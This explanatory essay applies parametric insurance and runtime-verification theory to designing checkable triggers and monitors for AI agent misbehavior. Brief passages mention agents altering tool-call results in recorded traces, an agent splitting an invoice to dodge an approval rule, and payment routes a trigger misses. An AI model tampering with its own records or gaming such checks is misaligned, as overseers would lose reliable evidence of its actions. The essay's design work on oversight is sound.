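# Writing verifiable triggers for when an AI agent has misbehaved

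## What is a verifiable trigger?

A trigger is a condition, written in advance, that sets off a stated consequence when it is met. It is verifiable if someone who was not present, such as a court or an auditor, can establish that the condition was met. Insurers have long sold policies that pay when an earthquake reaches a certain magnitude, without anyone inspecting the damage first. Researchers now propose similar triggers for AI agents, which are programs that companies use for tasks such as purchasing and customer service. If an agent broke a written rule, its supplier would lose a deposit without a lawsuit or negotiation.

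### Paying for the loss and paying for the event

Most insurance is indemnity insurance. When a policyholder suffers a loss, an adjuster assesses the amount and the insurer pays it, less any deductible and up to any limit. Parametric insurance, or index insurance, doesn't use an adjuster. The contract names a measured quantity, the index, and the insurer pays a set sum when the index crosses a threshold. NAIC's *Parametric Disaster Insurance*, a briefing from the association of US state insurance regulators, gives the example of a policy that pays $100,000 if an earthquake of magnitude 5.0 or greater occurs. The payment is the same however much damage the policyholder suffers.

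Parametric policies are attractive mainly because they can pay within weeks, while standard claims can take months or years. NAIC cites a study for Britain's former development ministry which concluded that parametric payments can be 3.5 times as effective as delayed aid payments. Because the comparison is with late aid, it supports paying early more than it supports choosing parametric over indemnity cover. Cost is another reason to use parametric policies, since the expense of assessing a claim can make a very small indemnity policy unprofitable to sell or too expensive to buy.

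Parametric cover also reduces moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else bears the loss. A homeowner who braces the walls before an earthquake still gets the whole payout and has less to repair. Fraud is also harder, because the policyholder can't fake an earthquake. Both advantages depend on the policyholder being unable to influence the index, and that assumption is much less safe for software than for earthquakes.

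The drawback for the buyer is that the payment may not match the loss. Insurers call this basis risk: the trigger can be met without the harm it stands for, or the harm can occur without meeting the trigger. Maier and Scherer (2025), in *Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance*, point out that a payout above the loss is also a problem, because it raises premiums. They apply their theory to insurance for cloud computing outages, so the idea already extends beyond weather insurance.

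In 2024 the World Bank arranged a $150 million catastrophe bond for Jamaica. Investors in such a bond lose principal to the sponsor if a stated disaster trigger is met. (Some writers have proposed similar bonds for AI disasters.) When Hurricane Beryl struck that July, the government declared the whole island a disaster area, but the bond paid nothing. The air pressure reading "was one or two millibars too high in one or two zones," a Moody's researcher explained in Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024). Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025, and nine days after landfall the firm responsible for the calculation confirmed a full payout, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026). The bond paid the $150 million set in the contract, while Moody's put the island's insured losses from Melissa at $3 billion to $5 billion, as reported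 in Insurance Journal's *Jamaica Catastrophe Bond Headed for Full Payout After Hurricane, World Bank Says* (2025).

The Beryl result drew complaints from Caribbean governments and from a group of climate-vulnerable countries, which called the terms too rigid. World Bank officials answered that a looser trigger would pay more often and so cost more in premiums. One of them told Fortune that the parameter is the core of the contract, not fine print. In *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*, the actuary Xuan You writes that buyers accept basis risk in return for fast, rules-based payout, and thinks many new buyers will not be familiar with this tradeoff.

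### The parts of a trigger

Any trigger has five parts: the quantity measured, the party that measures it, the threshold, the consequence, and the party that certifies that the trigger fired. All five are easy to see in the replacement bond that the World Bank (2026) priced for Jamaica in May 2026.

The quantity is a named storm's central pressure along its track. This pressure falls as the storm grows stronger. The threshold varies by location. The contract lays a grid of 19 boxes over the island and the surrounding waters and sets a pressure figure for each box. The trigger fires when a storm crosses a box with a central pressure below that box's figure. The consequence is a payout that rises from 30% of the $200 million at the threshold to the full amount for the strongest storms. The World Bank puts the chance of any payout at 3.86% a year.

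One organization measures the event, and another certifies whether the measurements meet the contract's terms. For Melissa, the US National Hurricane Center reported the storm's pressure and path, and a separate company, AIR Worldwide, calculated whether those numbers satisfied the contract, according to the World Bank's (2025) payout announcement. Moody's RMS does the second job on the new bond. This division is useful because the hurricane center publishes its readings for everyone and has no reason to care about the bond's terms, while the calculation agent applies a formula to numbers it did not produce. Contracts of this type often also name a backup data source, since an earthquake can knock out the sensors meant to measure it.

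The consequence of a trigger can be a transfer of control rather than a payment. Hart's Nobel lecture in economics, published as *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), describes research by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg on venture capital deals. In many of those deals, the investor gains control of the start-up's board if earnings or net worth fall below a stated level. Suspending an AI agent would work in much the same way, because the power to decide would pass to somebody else once the condition was met.

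### What the parties know and what they can prove

Economists who study contracts call a fact observable if the parties to the contract can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to an outsider. In Hart's running example, a power plant is located next to a coal mine. Suppose both managers know what it costs to dig the coal, but no judge could establish that cost. A clause tying the coal's price to it would then be unenforceable, because either side could deny what both know.

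In the same example, the contract's wording is another obstacle. The plant needs pure coal, but the contract does not list all the impurities that coal can have. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. A laboratory can measure ash, but because the contract does not mention it, the mine may be within its rights to deliver coal that is full of it. A specification gap is a case like this one, which the author of a condition would have wanted covered but the wording leaves out. Better record-keeping, which helps with facts that nobody can prove, does not close a specification gap.

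A method that Hart credits to Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole can, in theory, turn observable facts into verifiable ones. Suppose the mine's manager announces that her coal costs her $100 a ton (the figures here are invented). The plant may accept this or challenge it, claiming that the true cost is $80. If the plant challenges her, she immediately pays a large fine and must then choose whether to supply coal at the midpoint, $90. If her real cost is $80, she profits by supplying, which exposes the lie, and the plant collects the fine. If her real cost is $100, she would lose $10 on every ton, so she refuses, and the plant pays a fine for its false challenge. Because she can foresee these outcomes, she announces the true cost at the start. A court needs only the record of who announced, challenged and accepted what, and never has to find out the cost of coal.

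Hart knows of no real contract that uses the device, and he concludes that people are not as rational as the theory requires. In practice, whoever drafts a trigger has to choose an index that an outsider can already check, even when the fact that matters is a different one. Jamaica's government, for example, cares about wrecked houses and roads, but the payout on its bond depends on air pressure.

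### Agents, traces and misbehavior

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a program made of a reasoning engine, typically a large language model, and a harness. The harness is the surrounding software that passes messages to and from the user and runs the agent's tools. The agent acts through these tools, for example to send an email or make a payment. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) treats an agent's tools as fixing its action space, the set of things it can do in the world. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality as properties of agents, but notes that the field has no standard way of measuring autonomy. Tool calls are therefore a better basis for a trigger than autonomy, because each call leaves something to record.

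An agent's trace is the recorded sequence of its actions and their results. In the system that Hua and colleagues built, the trace holds the name of each tool the agent used, the inputs it supplied, the result the tool returned, and any decision by the user to permit or refuse an action. A trace is evidence only if the agent cannot rewrite it. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR into an attack by OpenAI agents on the Hugging Face platform. It found that agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. Hua and colleagues' system sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record after every step, so the user can detect any later change to the steps it covers.

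An agent misbehaves when it does something its principals, the people or organizations it acts for, forbade or would have forbidden, whether or not harm follows. Suppose an agent that buys supplies for a company has been told to get a manager's approval for any payment above $10,000. If it pays the usual paper supplier $12,000 without asking, it has misbehaved, even if the price is fair, the paper arrives, and the manager would have said yes. But if the company loses a $40,000 deposit because a furniture maker goes bankrupt before delivering anything, the agent has done nothing wrong as long as it got approval before paying.

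Whoever writes a trigger for an agent has to decide whether it should track harm or disobedience. Hurricane insurance doesn't involve this choice, because storms have no instructions to disobey. A trigger meant to compensate the company should track harm. One meant to reveal that an agent is unreliable before it does something expensive should catch disobedience such as the $12,000 payment. The second half of the definition, what the principals "would have forbidden", is also hard to prove, because the manager may be quite sure what she would have said but has no record of it to show an auditor.

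Conditions can also change around an agent that follows every instruction. Inputs or conditions are out of distribution when they differ from those on which a system was trained or tested. If the company's engineers tested the purchasing agent only on dollar invoices from familiar suppliers, and the company then buys a Japanese subsidiary whose invoices arrive in yen, those invoices are out of distribution. The agent may handle them well, but a cautious company might still want a trigger that suspends it until someone has looked into the change.

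### The purchasing agent's bond

Suppose the firm supplying the purchasing agent backs it with a $100,000 bond. The supplier forfeits the bond if the agent makes any payment above $10,000 without recorded approval. The contract still has to settle some details for each part of this trigger.

| Part of the trigger | In this bond | What the wording must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | The amount of each payment, and whether an approval for it is on record | Whether a deposit or a payment in yen counts, and at what exchange rate |
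| Who measures | The company's payment system, which logs payments and approvals | Who can edit the log |
| Threshold | One payment above $10,000 with no approval on record | Whether the approval must come before the payment |
| Consequence | The supplier forfeits $100,000 to the company | Whether a second violation costs anything more |
| Who certifies | An outside auditor who reads the log | What happens if the log is missing |

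The bond is fully parametric, so the supplier forfeits the same amount whether the payment was $10,001 or $5 million. The condition also requires that no approval exists, which an auditor can certify only if any approval would have been logged. If the manager approves a purchase by telephone and nobody logs it, the trigger still fires.

Working designs come close to this example. The rules that Hua and colleagues implemented include a ban on payments above a set cap and a ban on destructive actions without permission. A proven violation releases a fixed sum from a deposit made by the agent's provider. Their contract also answers several of the questions in the table. An approval must precede the action and match the exact tool and inputs, and each rule can pay out at most once per session. A provider that fails to hand over a matching trace within three days loses the claim, so it cannot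 avoid paying by withholding evidence. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes a mixed arrangement, in which the penalty is close to parametric and the compensation is closer to indemnity. The business behind an agent can lose its collateral over an unauthorized transfer, while a claim by the injured party pays the claimed loss up to a limit.

Early evidence is mixed on whether people can write such conditions precisely enough to transfer the money without a dispute. Across three benchmarks, Hua and colleagues' rules caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs with violations and raised a false alarm in 6.7% of the runs without them. Detection exceeded 90% on a benchmark of known attacks, where the researchers could write rules against the attackers' specific goals, but was below 20% on customer-service tasks, where much of the evidence of what the customer had agreed to was in ordinary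 conversation.

Nearly everyone involved can influence the purchasing agent's index, whereas nobody can lower the air pressure over Kingston to collect on a bond. The company receives $100,000 if a single approval fails to reach its own log, so it has a reason to keep one out. An agent that wants to avoid asking for approval can split a $12,000 invoice into two payments of $6,000.

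## What does it cost when the trigger and the harm come apart?

An index can be wrong even if nobody tampers with it. Basis risk, the mismatch between trigger and harm, produces missed events, when harm occurs and the trigger does not fire, and false alarms, when the trigger fires without any harm. Much of what economists know about the effects of these errors comes from insurance for poor farmers that pays when a weather station records too little rain. In trials in two Indian states, only 5–10% of households in the study areas bought this insurance, although the great majority named rainfall as their most important risk. Demand also seemed lowest among the most risk-averse people.

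Researchers had suggested that farmers misunderstood the product, distrusted the insurer or had no cash to spare. *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance* (Clarke, 2011) offered another explanation, that many of these policies were a bad buy, especially for the most cautious farmers.

### Four outcomes of an index policy

Clarke's model allows one possible loss, of a known size, and an index that either pays or does not. Three probabilities describe how the two are related:

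- p is the chance of a loss.
- q is the chance that the index pays.
- r is the chance of a loss with no payout.

A fourth number, the pricing multiple m, is the premium divided by the average payout. At m = 1, a buyer gets back what she pays, on average over many years. At m = 1.5, she pays $1.50 for each dollar she can expect back.

Suppose a farmer has wealth of 100 and a 10% chance of losing 50 (p = 0.1). She buys full cover, which pays 50 when the trigger fires, and this also has a 10% chance (q = 0.1). The loss and the payout usually coincide, but there is a 3% chance of a loss with no payout (r = 0.03). The premium is 1.5 times the expected payout, so she pays 1.5 × 0.1 × 50 = 7.5.

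| Outcome | Probability | In the example | Wealth without cover | Wealth with full cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loss, no payout | 1 − q − r | 87% | 100 | 92.5 |
| No loss, payout (false alarm) | q + r − p | 3% | 100 | 142.5 |
| Loss, payout | p − r | 7% | 50 | 92.5 |
| Loss, no payout (missed event) | r | 3% | 50 | 42.5 |

Without the policy, the worst she can end up with is 50. Buying it lowers that to 42.5, because she can lose both her crop and the premium. Buying half as much cover lowers it to 46.25. An infinitely cautious buyer, who judges every choice by its worst outcome, would therefore buy no cover. The same buyer would take full indemnity insurance at the same price, since it would leave her with 92.5 whatever happened.

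### Who should buy

When m is above 1, the policy loses money on average (in the example, average wealth falls from 95 to 92.5), so a buyer who doesn't mind risk has no reason to purchase it. An infinitely cautious buyer doesn't purchase it either. Most people fall between these extremes, and demand comes from them. For two standard families of preferences, Clarke proved that demand first rises and then falls as buyers become more averse to risk.

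The table below applies Clarke's formula for one of these families to the farmer's policy. The buyers differ only in how much they dislike risk. The first column measures this by the most each would pay for a perfect policy, one that paid 50 after every loss and at no other time.

| Most the buyer would pay for perfect cover | Share of the loss the buyer insures with the index policy |
|---|---|
| 6.3 | None |
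| 17.8 | 57% |
| 38.5 | 26% |
| 44.2 | 13% |

The buyer who needs protection most would pay 44.2 for perfect cover, but insures less than a quarter as much as the buyer who would pay 17.8.

A higher r always reduces demand in the model, but price and wealth don't always move demand in one direction. Demand can rise with the price because a more expensive policy also makes the buyer poorer, and a poorer buyer may want more cover. At a fair price (m = 1), every risk-averse buyer wants some cover but not full cover.

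Clarke also showed that no risk-averse person, however cautious, should buy a policy whose average payout in years of loss is no more than its premium. The farmer's policy passes this test easily. For each dollar of cover, it costs 15 cents and pays an average of 70 cents in years of loss, so it would fail only if the multiple reached 7. But a policy that passes may still be worth buying only in small amounts. Suppose losses and payouts each occur one year in five, a third of losses go unpaid, and the multiple is 3. Clarke calculates that nobody should insure more than 4.5% of the loss, provided people mind a given risk less as they grow richer.

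One remedy is gap insurance, which pays something after a missed event. Clarke shows that refunding the premium would be enough to make the most cautious buyers want full cover. But somebody must then establish that a loss occurred, which index insurance was meant to avoid. Clarke suggests leaving this to extended families or close-knit villages, whose members can see each other's fields. In contract theory terms, a neighbor's failed crop is observable to them even when it is not verifiable to an insurer.

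How an official counts the errors can matter as much as how often they happen. Suppose the poverty line in the example is 80. Full cover cuts the chance of falling below it from 10% to 3%, so a government that only counts the number of poor people would consider it a success. But full cover also lowers average wealth and leaves the 3% with less than they would have had without insurance. Clarke notes that a government trying to reduce the number of poor people might subsidize index insurance even if every buyer would prefer the subsidy in cash.

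### The evidence from maize and rainfall

Clarke applied the theory to weather insurance for maize in 31 subdistricts of an unnamed developing country. Each of the 261 records from 1999 to 2007 matched a subdistrict's average maize yield to the payment its policy would have made. Clarke sorted the records by yield into 20 groups. In the group with the lowest yields, the policy would have paid nothing for five of the 13 harvests.

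Payments averaged 52.0% of the maximum in the worst group and 29.7% over all the records, a ratio of about 1.75. If the premium is more than 1.75 times expected claims, it exceeds the average payment even in the worst harvests, so no risk-averse buyer should purchase the policy. Other researchers had estimated multiples between 1.75 and 5.26 for seven unsubsidized policies in India, so the Indian farmers who bought little or nothing may have judged these products correctly.

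That conclusion assumes that the Indian policies tracked harvests about as badly as the maize policies did. Clarke's data are also averages over whole subdistricts, which hide individual farms that fail while their neighbors do well, so an individual farmer probably faced more basis risk than the figures show. Past records can also mislead when farming changes, as happened in Malawi, where the model behind a drought policy assumed a slower-growing maize than many farmers had planted. The journal version, Clarke (2016), presents a simple ratio for monitoring basis risk.

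Kodama, Miura and Sakurai (2021), in *Basis Risk and Low Demand for Weather Index Insurance*, tested whether real buyers respond to r. They sold rainfall insurance to farmers in southern Zambia over three growing seasons, changing the payout thresholds and the weather stations between years. Rain records from the farmers' own plots let them estimate each household's chance of a drought with no payout. When that chance fell by 5 percentage points, households bought 32–38% more insurance. But they had been buying so little that the insured share of their expected loss rose by only 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points. Kodama and colleagues concluded that reducing basis risk there would cost more than it was worth.

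### Two hurricanes and one bond

Under the same terms, Jamaica's $150 million catastrophe bond paid nothing for Hurricane Beryl and paid in full for Hurricane Melissa. Payouts depended on a storm's central pressure in each of 19 geographic boxes, as they do for the bond's 2026 replacement.

Beryl's center passed 15–20 nautical miles south of Jamaica, and the strongest winds stayed just offshore, according to the official storm report, *Hurricane Beryl* (Beven, Fritz and Alaka, 2025). The storm still dropped 8 to 12 inches of rain on much of the island, and flooding caused three of the four deaths that the media reported in Jamaica. The bond's index did not include rain. Beryl crossed six of the 19 boxes without reaching the required pressure in any of them, according to Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe Bonds Dodge Losses After Beryl Hits Jamaica* (2024). The smallest possible payout was 30%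 of the bond, so narrowly missing the trigger cost Jamaica at least $45 million.

Melissa made landfall with an estimated central pressure of 892 millibars, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025). Its pressure was still about 921 millibars when it left the island's north coast, according to *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2024*, the bond's entry in Artemis' market directory. Beryl's pressure was 952 millibars on the morning it approached, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Beryl Intermediate Advisory Number 19A* (2024). The estimate of Melissa's damage comes from The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026).

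| | Beryl, July 2024 | Melissa, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Path of the center | 15–20 nautical miles south of the coast | Across the island |
| Central pressure | 952 millibars on approach | 892 millibars at landfall |
| Deaths in Jamaica | 4 | 45 |
| Estimated losses in Jamaica | $995 million | $8.8 billion |
| Payout from the bond | Nothing | $150 million |

Whether Beryl was a missed event depends on which harm the bond was meant to cover. When the bond was issued, World Bank (2024) quoted Jamaica's finance minister, who wanted money for emergencies after "a direct hit by a high intensity hurricane." Beryl was not a direct hit, so by that standard the bond did not miss it. Insurance Journal similarly describes the bond as the top of a tower of insurance, meant only for the most extreme storms. But if the harm is damage to Jamaica, Beryl caused $995 million of it and the bond did not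 pay.

Another of Jamaica's policies did pay out for Beryl. CCRIF (2024), the Caribbean's regional disaster insurer, uses a model to estimate a government's losses from wind and storm surge, and it calculated that it owed Jamaica $16.6 million. Morsink, Clarke and Mapfumo (2016), in *How to Measure Whether Index Insurance Provides Reliable Protection*, propose separately measuring how well a policy captures losses from the peril named in the contract, such as drought, and how well it covers a farmer's production losses from any cause. A policy can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, and a buyer who has only heard about the first may be shocked when it doesn't cover a loss.

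The bond was expensive by the standards of the maize example. Artemis reports an expected loss to investors of 1.5% and a margin of 7% a year, so Jamaica's cover cost about 4.7 times its expected payout. It could still be a good purchase, because the limit of 1.75 came from how poorly the maize policies tracked harvests. By Clarke's test, the bond is worth considering if it pays more than 7% of its value, on average, in years with a serious loss. It paid nothing for one serious hurricane and 100% for the other. Two storms are too few to establish a reliable average, but theirs was 50%, far above 7%.

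Jamaica's 2026 replacement bond has a 3.86% annual chance of paying something, compared with 2.34% for the old one. A different firm modeled the risk, so some of the increase may come from the modeling rather than a looser trigger. Under the new terms, a pressure of 900 millibars or lower in any box could trigger the full payout, according to Artemis' *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2026*.

### When misbehavior is rare

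The same four outcomes apply to a monitor that watches AI agents. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs, each of them one task from start to finish, and misbehave in 100. The monitor raises an alarm in 90% of the bad runs and in 0.5% of the good ones. (These figures are invented, and the table rounds them.)

| | No alarm | Alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent behaved | 994,900 | 5,000 | 999,900 |
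| Agent misbehaved | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 994,910 | 5,090 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of about 5,090 alarms are true, or less than 2%. The monitor is rarely wrong about any one run, but good runs are so much more common than bad ones that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true ones. Catching more bad runs would hardly help, since a monitor that caught all 100 would still be wrong in 98% of its alarms. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 11,000.

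The farmer's policy paid exactly as often as losses occurred, so false alarms and missed events were equally likely. Here, alarms are about 50 times as common as misbehavior. A run that sets off an alarm is still 177 times as likely to be bad as a run chosen at random. That makes alarms very useful for deciding which runs to read, but an alarm is weak grounds for taking $100,000 from anyone.

Hua and colleagues reported a 63.6% detection rate and a 6.7% false-alarm rate on a benchmark. If those rates held for agents that misbehave once in 10,000 runs, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be true. Benchmarks contain far more violations than ordinary work does, so the two rates are of little use for judging a trigger without an estimate of how common the misbehavior is.

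A trigger that compares entries in a log should do much better than one that scores suspicious behavior, but it can still report false violations. In the purchasing example, the agent's supplier forfeits a bond if a payment above $10,000 has no recorded approval. If the agent makes 10,000 such payments, all properly approved, and the log loses one approval in a thousand, the auditor will find ten false violations.

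### When the consequence is a penalty

A false alarm benefits an insured farmer, leaving her with 142.5 in the example, more than any other outcome does, though she has paid for this possibility in her premium. If the trigger instead takes money from the agent's operator, the business that runs the agent, a false alarm penalizes a business that did nothing wrong.

| | Payout to an insured farmer | Penalty on an agent's operator |
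|---|---|---|
| Harm, trigger fires | The farmer recovers her loss | The operator pays for real misbehavior |
| No harm, trigger fires | The farmer gets a windfall | An innocent operator pays |
| Harm, trigger silent | The farmer bears the loss and the premium | The operator escapes, and a victim may get nothing |
| No harm, trigger silent | The farmer is out the premium | Nothing happens |

If the operator in the million-run example forfeited $1,000 for every alarm, it would lose about $5.09 million, of which $90,000 would be for actual misbehavior. With a perfect monitor, it would lose $100,000. The operator would presumably raise its prices by about $5 a run to make up the difference.

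If the forfeited money goes to the customers, they get back, on average, what they paid in higher prices. The system is wasteful but not ruinous, as long as the operator can afford to tie up the money. Suspension is worse in this respect, because nobody receives what the operator loses. If each alarm stopped an agent for an hour, false alarms would waste 5,000 hours of work.

False alarms do less damage to the operator's incentive to prevent misbehavior. Deterrence depends on how much more likely a penalty becomes when the agent misbehaves, and here the chance rises from 0.5% to 90%. Preventing one bad run therefore saves the operator $895 on average, almost as much as if there were no false alarms. The penalties are much less useful for telling a careful operator from a careless one. An operator whose agents misbehaved ten times as often, in 1,000 runs out of a million, would set off about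 5,900 alarms and pay only 16% more.

### Choosing the threshold

Many monitors give each run a score and raise an alarm when it reaches a threshold that someone has chosen. Lowering the threshold catches more bad runs but also flags more good ones. The following figures, also invented, show the monitor at three thresholds on the same million runs.

| Setting | Bad runs caught | Bad runs missed | False alarms |
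|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 5,000 |
| Loose | 98 | 2 | 50,000 |

Moving from the strict trigger to the middle one catches 30 more bad runs but adds 4,900 false alarms, or about 163 for each extra bad run caught. The move is worthwhile only if missing a bad run is more than 163 times as bad as a false alarm. Moving from the middle trigger to the loose one adds about 5,600 false alarms for each extra bad run caught.

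Suppose a missed event costs $100,000. If an alarm sends a customer a small payment and a false alarm costs $10 in handling, the ratio of the two costs is 10,000 to 1 and the loose setting is best. If an alarm suspends an agent and a mistaken suspension costs $2,000, the ratio is 50 to 1 and the strict setting is best. So a monitor for one kind of misbehavior should have different thresholds depending on what the alarm does. In general, an alarm should fire when the probability of misbehavior exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed event. That threshold is about 2% for the suspension and about 0.01% for the small payment.

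In recent work on parametric insurance, Maier and Scherer apply similar reasoning to the size of the payout. They take the trigger as given and work out how much to pay when it fires, if the buyer minds being underpaid more than being overpaid. They use an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to errors on one side. Suppose that when the trigger fires, the true loss is equally likely to be 20 or 80. The best payout is the ordinary average, 50, if both errors matter equally, and 65 if underpayment counts three times as much.

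Maier and Scherer expect underpayment to weigh at least as heavily as overpayment, because policyholders are less sensitive to receiving too much. In a penalty, the operator is the one who overpays, so a contract written to protect innocent operators would reverse the weights. If overcharging counts three times as much as undercharging, the same formula sets the forfeit at 35. A bond that both punishes the operator and compensates the victim must use one amount for both or pay the victim partly from another source.

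*Optimal basis risk weighting in expectile-based parametric insurance* (2026) derives the weight from the buyer's preferences instead of assuming it. For some buyers, no optimal weight exists. Some of them would rather go uninsured than buy any parametric contract. Others would always accept a higher premium and more overpayment in return for less underpayment, and would presumably prefer full indemnity cover. That matches Clarke's infinitely cautious buyer, who refuses the index policy but would buy ordinary insurance.

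Grading the consequence may help more than improving the threshold. *NatPar* (2026), a study of insurance against natural disasters, compared optimized triggers with triggers set at a fixed high percentile, keeping the average annual payout the same. When payouts rose gradually with the index, the optimized triggers started paying earlier and reduced the variance of the mismatch between payout and loss by roughly 8–24%. Optimizing the trigger made almost no difference when the policy paid all or nothing, because the fixed average payout already determined where the trigger had to be. Jamaica's bond had graded payouts above its threshold, but they jumped from zero to $45 million at the threshold. A scale that began close to zero would have made a near miss like Beryl's matter less, although the same premium would have bought smaller payouts for some other storms.

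Adding a second condition can also reduce false alarms. FloodFlash, which sells parametric flood cover, requires its US customers, but not its British ones, to prove that they suffered some damage before it pays, though not how much. *When Indemnity Insurance Fails* (2025) concludes that the American rule materially reduces basis risk. The purchasing agent's bond could similarly require the company to show that the unapproved payment cost it something before the supplier forfeits any money. This would spare the supplier when an approval went missing from the log without causing harm. It would also excuse the agent that paid the usual paper supplier $12,000 without asking.

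## Which kinds of misbehavior can be written as a checkable condition?

It is easy to prove from a log that a purchasing agent made a payment above $10,000 with no approval on file, but harder to prove that it favors certain suppliers or lied to the manager. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied which statements about a program can be proved or disproved from a record of its behavior. Their results show which instructions can be used as triggers as written and which need rewording first.

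### Bad things and good things

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a run of a program as a sequence of states that may go on forever. A property is a set of runs, and a program has the property if all its possible runs belong to the set. They define two kinds:

- A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. Every run that breaks it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing the program does afterwards can repair the breach.
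- A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens. However a run has begun, it can still continue in a way that satisfies the property.

"The agent never pays more than $10,000 without prior approval" is a safety property. The log entry for the first unapproved payment proves the breach, and an approval the next day doesn't undo it. "The agent eventually pays every approved invoice" is a liveness property. The agent could still pay a two-year-old invoice tomorrow, so no log is long enough to prove a breach.

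Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. Suppose a company tells its agent to wait for a manager to approve each invoice and then pay it. The safety part is that the agent never pays an invoice before it is approved, and the liveness part is that the agent eventually pays each approved invoice. A log can prove that the agent paid too early, but not that it will never pay, so a trigger based on the whole instruction would fire only for early payments.

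### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines what a monitor can enforce if it watches a single run and halts the program just before a forbidden step. Such a monitor can't see the other runs the program might have produced. It also can't see the future, so it has to judge each run by what has happened so far. And if it rejects a run, it has to do so after a finite number of steps. Schneider proved that any policy a monitor can enforce under these limits is a safety property.

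The monitor can be very simple. Schneider's first example is a policy that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this policy needs only two states. It allows everything in the first state, then moves to the second when the program reads a file, where it allows everything except sending. A monitor for the purchasing agent would keep a list of approvals and block any payment above $10,000 that did not match one.

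"Send" is hard to define because a program may have many ways to send a message, some obscure. The policy works only if the definition covers them all. The purchasing agent, for example, might be able to pay by bank transfer, company card or standing order. A trigger that mentions only bank transfers has a specification gap because it misses the other two.

In another of Schneider's examples, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but the seller can comply by doing nothing. Delivery is a good thing that has to happen eventually, and halting the seller can't make it happen. Later researchers showed that monitors can enforce more than safety properties if they can also insert or hold back actions.

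### Adding a deadline

Setting a deadline for an action makes it possible to tell from a log that the agent failed to take it. "The agent pays every approved invoice within 30 days" is a safety property because once the agent misses the deadline, no later payment can undo the breach. Schneider describes the same change in computer security, where a promise that nobody will wait forever for a shared resource becomes a safety property once it limits the wait to a set number of seconds.

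Schneider also points out that a monitor can't enforce the second promise, because time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program. A monitor can enforce a limit counted in the program's own steps, since a halted program takes no more steps. This affects which consequence to choose, because a bond can pay out on day 31, but suspending the agent on day 29 would only delay the invoice.

The deadline is also an index, so it has basis risk too. The company wants to avoid late fees and angry suppliers, and 30 days is a rough stand-in for that. The trigger fires even if a supplier has agreed to wait while the two sides sort out a wrong delivery, so that the delay harms nobody. It doesn't fire if a small supplier needed its money in 10 days and received it in 29. The auditor also needs a record of when each invoice arrived and some assurance that nobody paid it by another route.

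### Comparing one run with another

Suppose a shop uses an agent to quote prices and requires it to treat customers alike, which the contract defines as quoting the same price for the same order. If the log of one run shows the agent quoting Ms. Lopez $60, that log can't prove a violation by itself, but it can when combined with a second log in which the agent quotes Mr. Berg $50 for the same order. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls this kind of requirement a hyperproperty because it applies to a set of runs, and no single run can violate it.

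Two runs are enough to prove a breach of the shop's rule. Clarkson and Schneider showed that when a fixed number of runs is enough to prove a breach, checking the rule reduces to checking an ordinary safety property of that many copies of the system running side by side. An auditor can do something similar by sending the agent the same order under two names.

Violations of other hyperproperties cannot be proved from any finite number of runs. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a service contract that requires an average response time below one second over all of a system's runs. However slow the runs so far, enough fast ones could still bring the average down. They note that a maximum response time in each run would be an ordinary safety property. A contract could also specify which runs count, such as all those in a calendar quarter, so that the average can be calculated when the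 quarter ends.

Language models add another difficulty because the same model can give different answers to the same request. Suppose the shop's agent offers a discount to half of its customers at random. A trigger that compared the prices of two identical orders would then fire half the time. A better trigger would send 400 identical orders under each of two groups of names, and fire if one group received at least 40 more discounts than the other. For the random agent, this would happen about once in 200 audits. The trigger would almost always catch an agent that gave discounts to 60% of one group and 40% of the other. But if the true rates were 52.5% and 47.5%, it would catch the agent only about 8% of the time. The contract therefore has to state how much unequal treatment is acceptable, which the phrase "treats customers alike" does not specify.

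Secrecy is a hyperproperty too. Whether an email reveals a rival's bid depends partly on what the agent would have written if the bid had been different. Engineers replace such a requirement with a stricter rule that a monitor can check. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of blocking all email once an agent has read a calendar. This rule prevents private appointments from leaking by email, but it also blocks harmless messages.

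### What Rice's theorem rules out

A buyer might prefer a guarantee that the agent will never misbehave to a bond that pays when it does. Rice's theorem, from 1953, limits such guarantees. It concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it does.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to AI systems. To see the idea behind the proof, suppose a verifier could inspect any agent and correctly decide whether it would ever make an unapproved payment. A programmer could then build an agent that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the agent's own code. The agent makes an unapproved payment if the verdict is "safe" and never makes one if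 the verdict is "unsafe". The verifier is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

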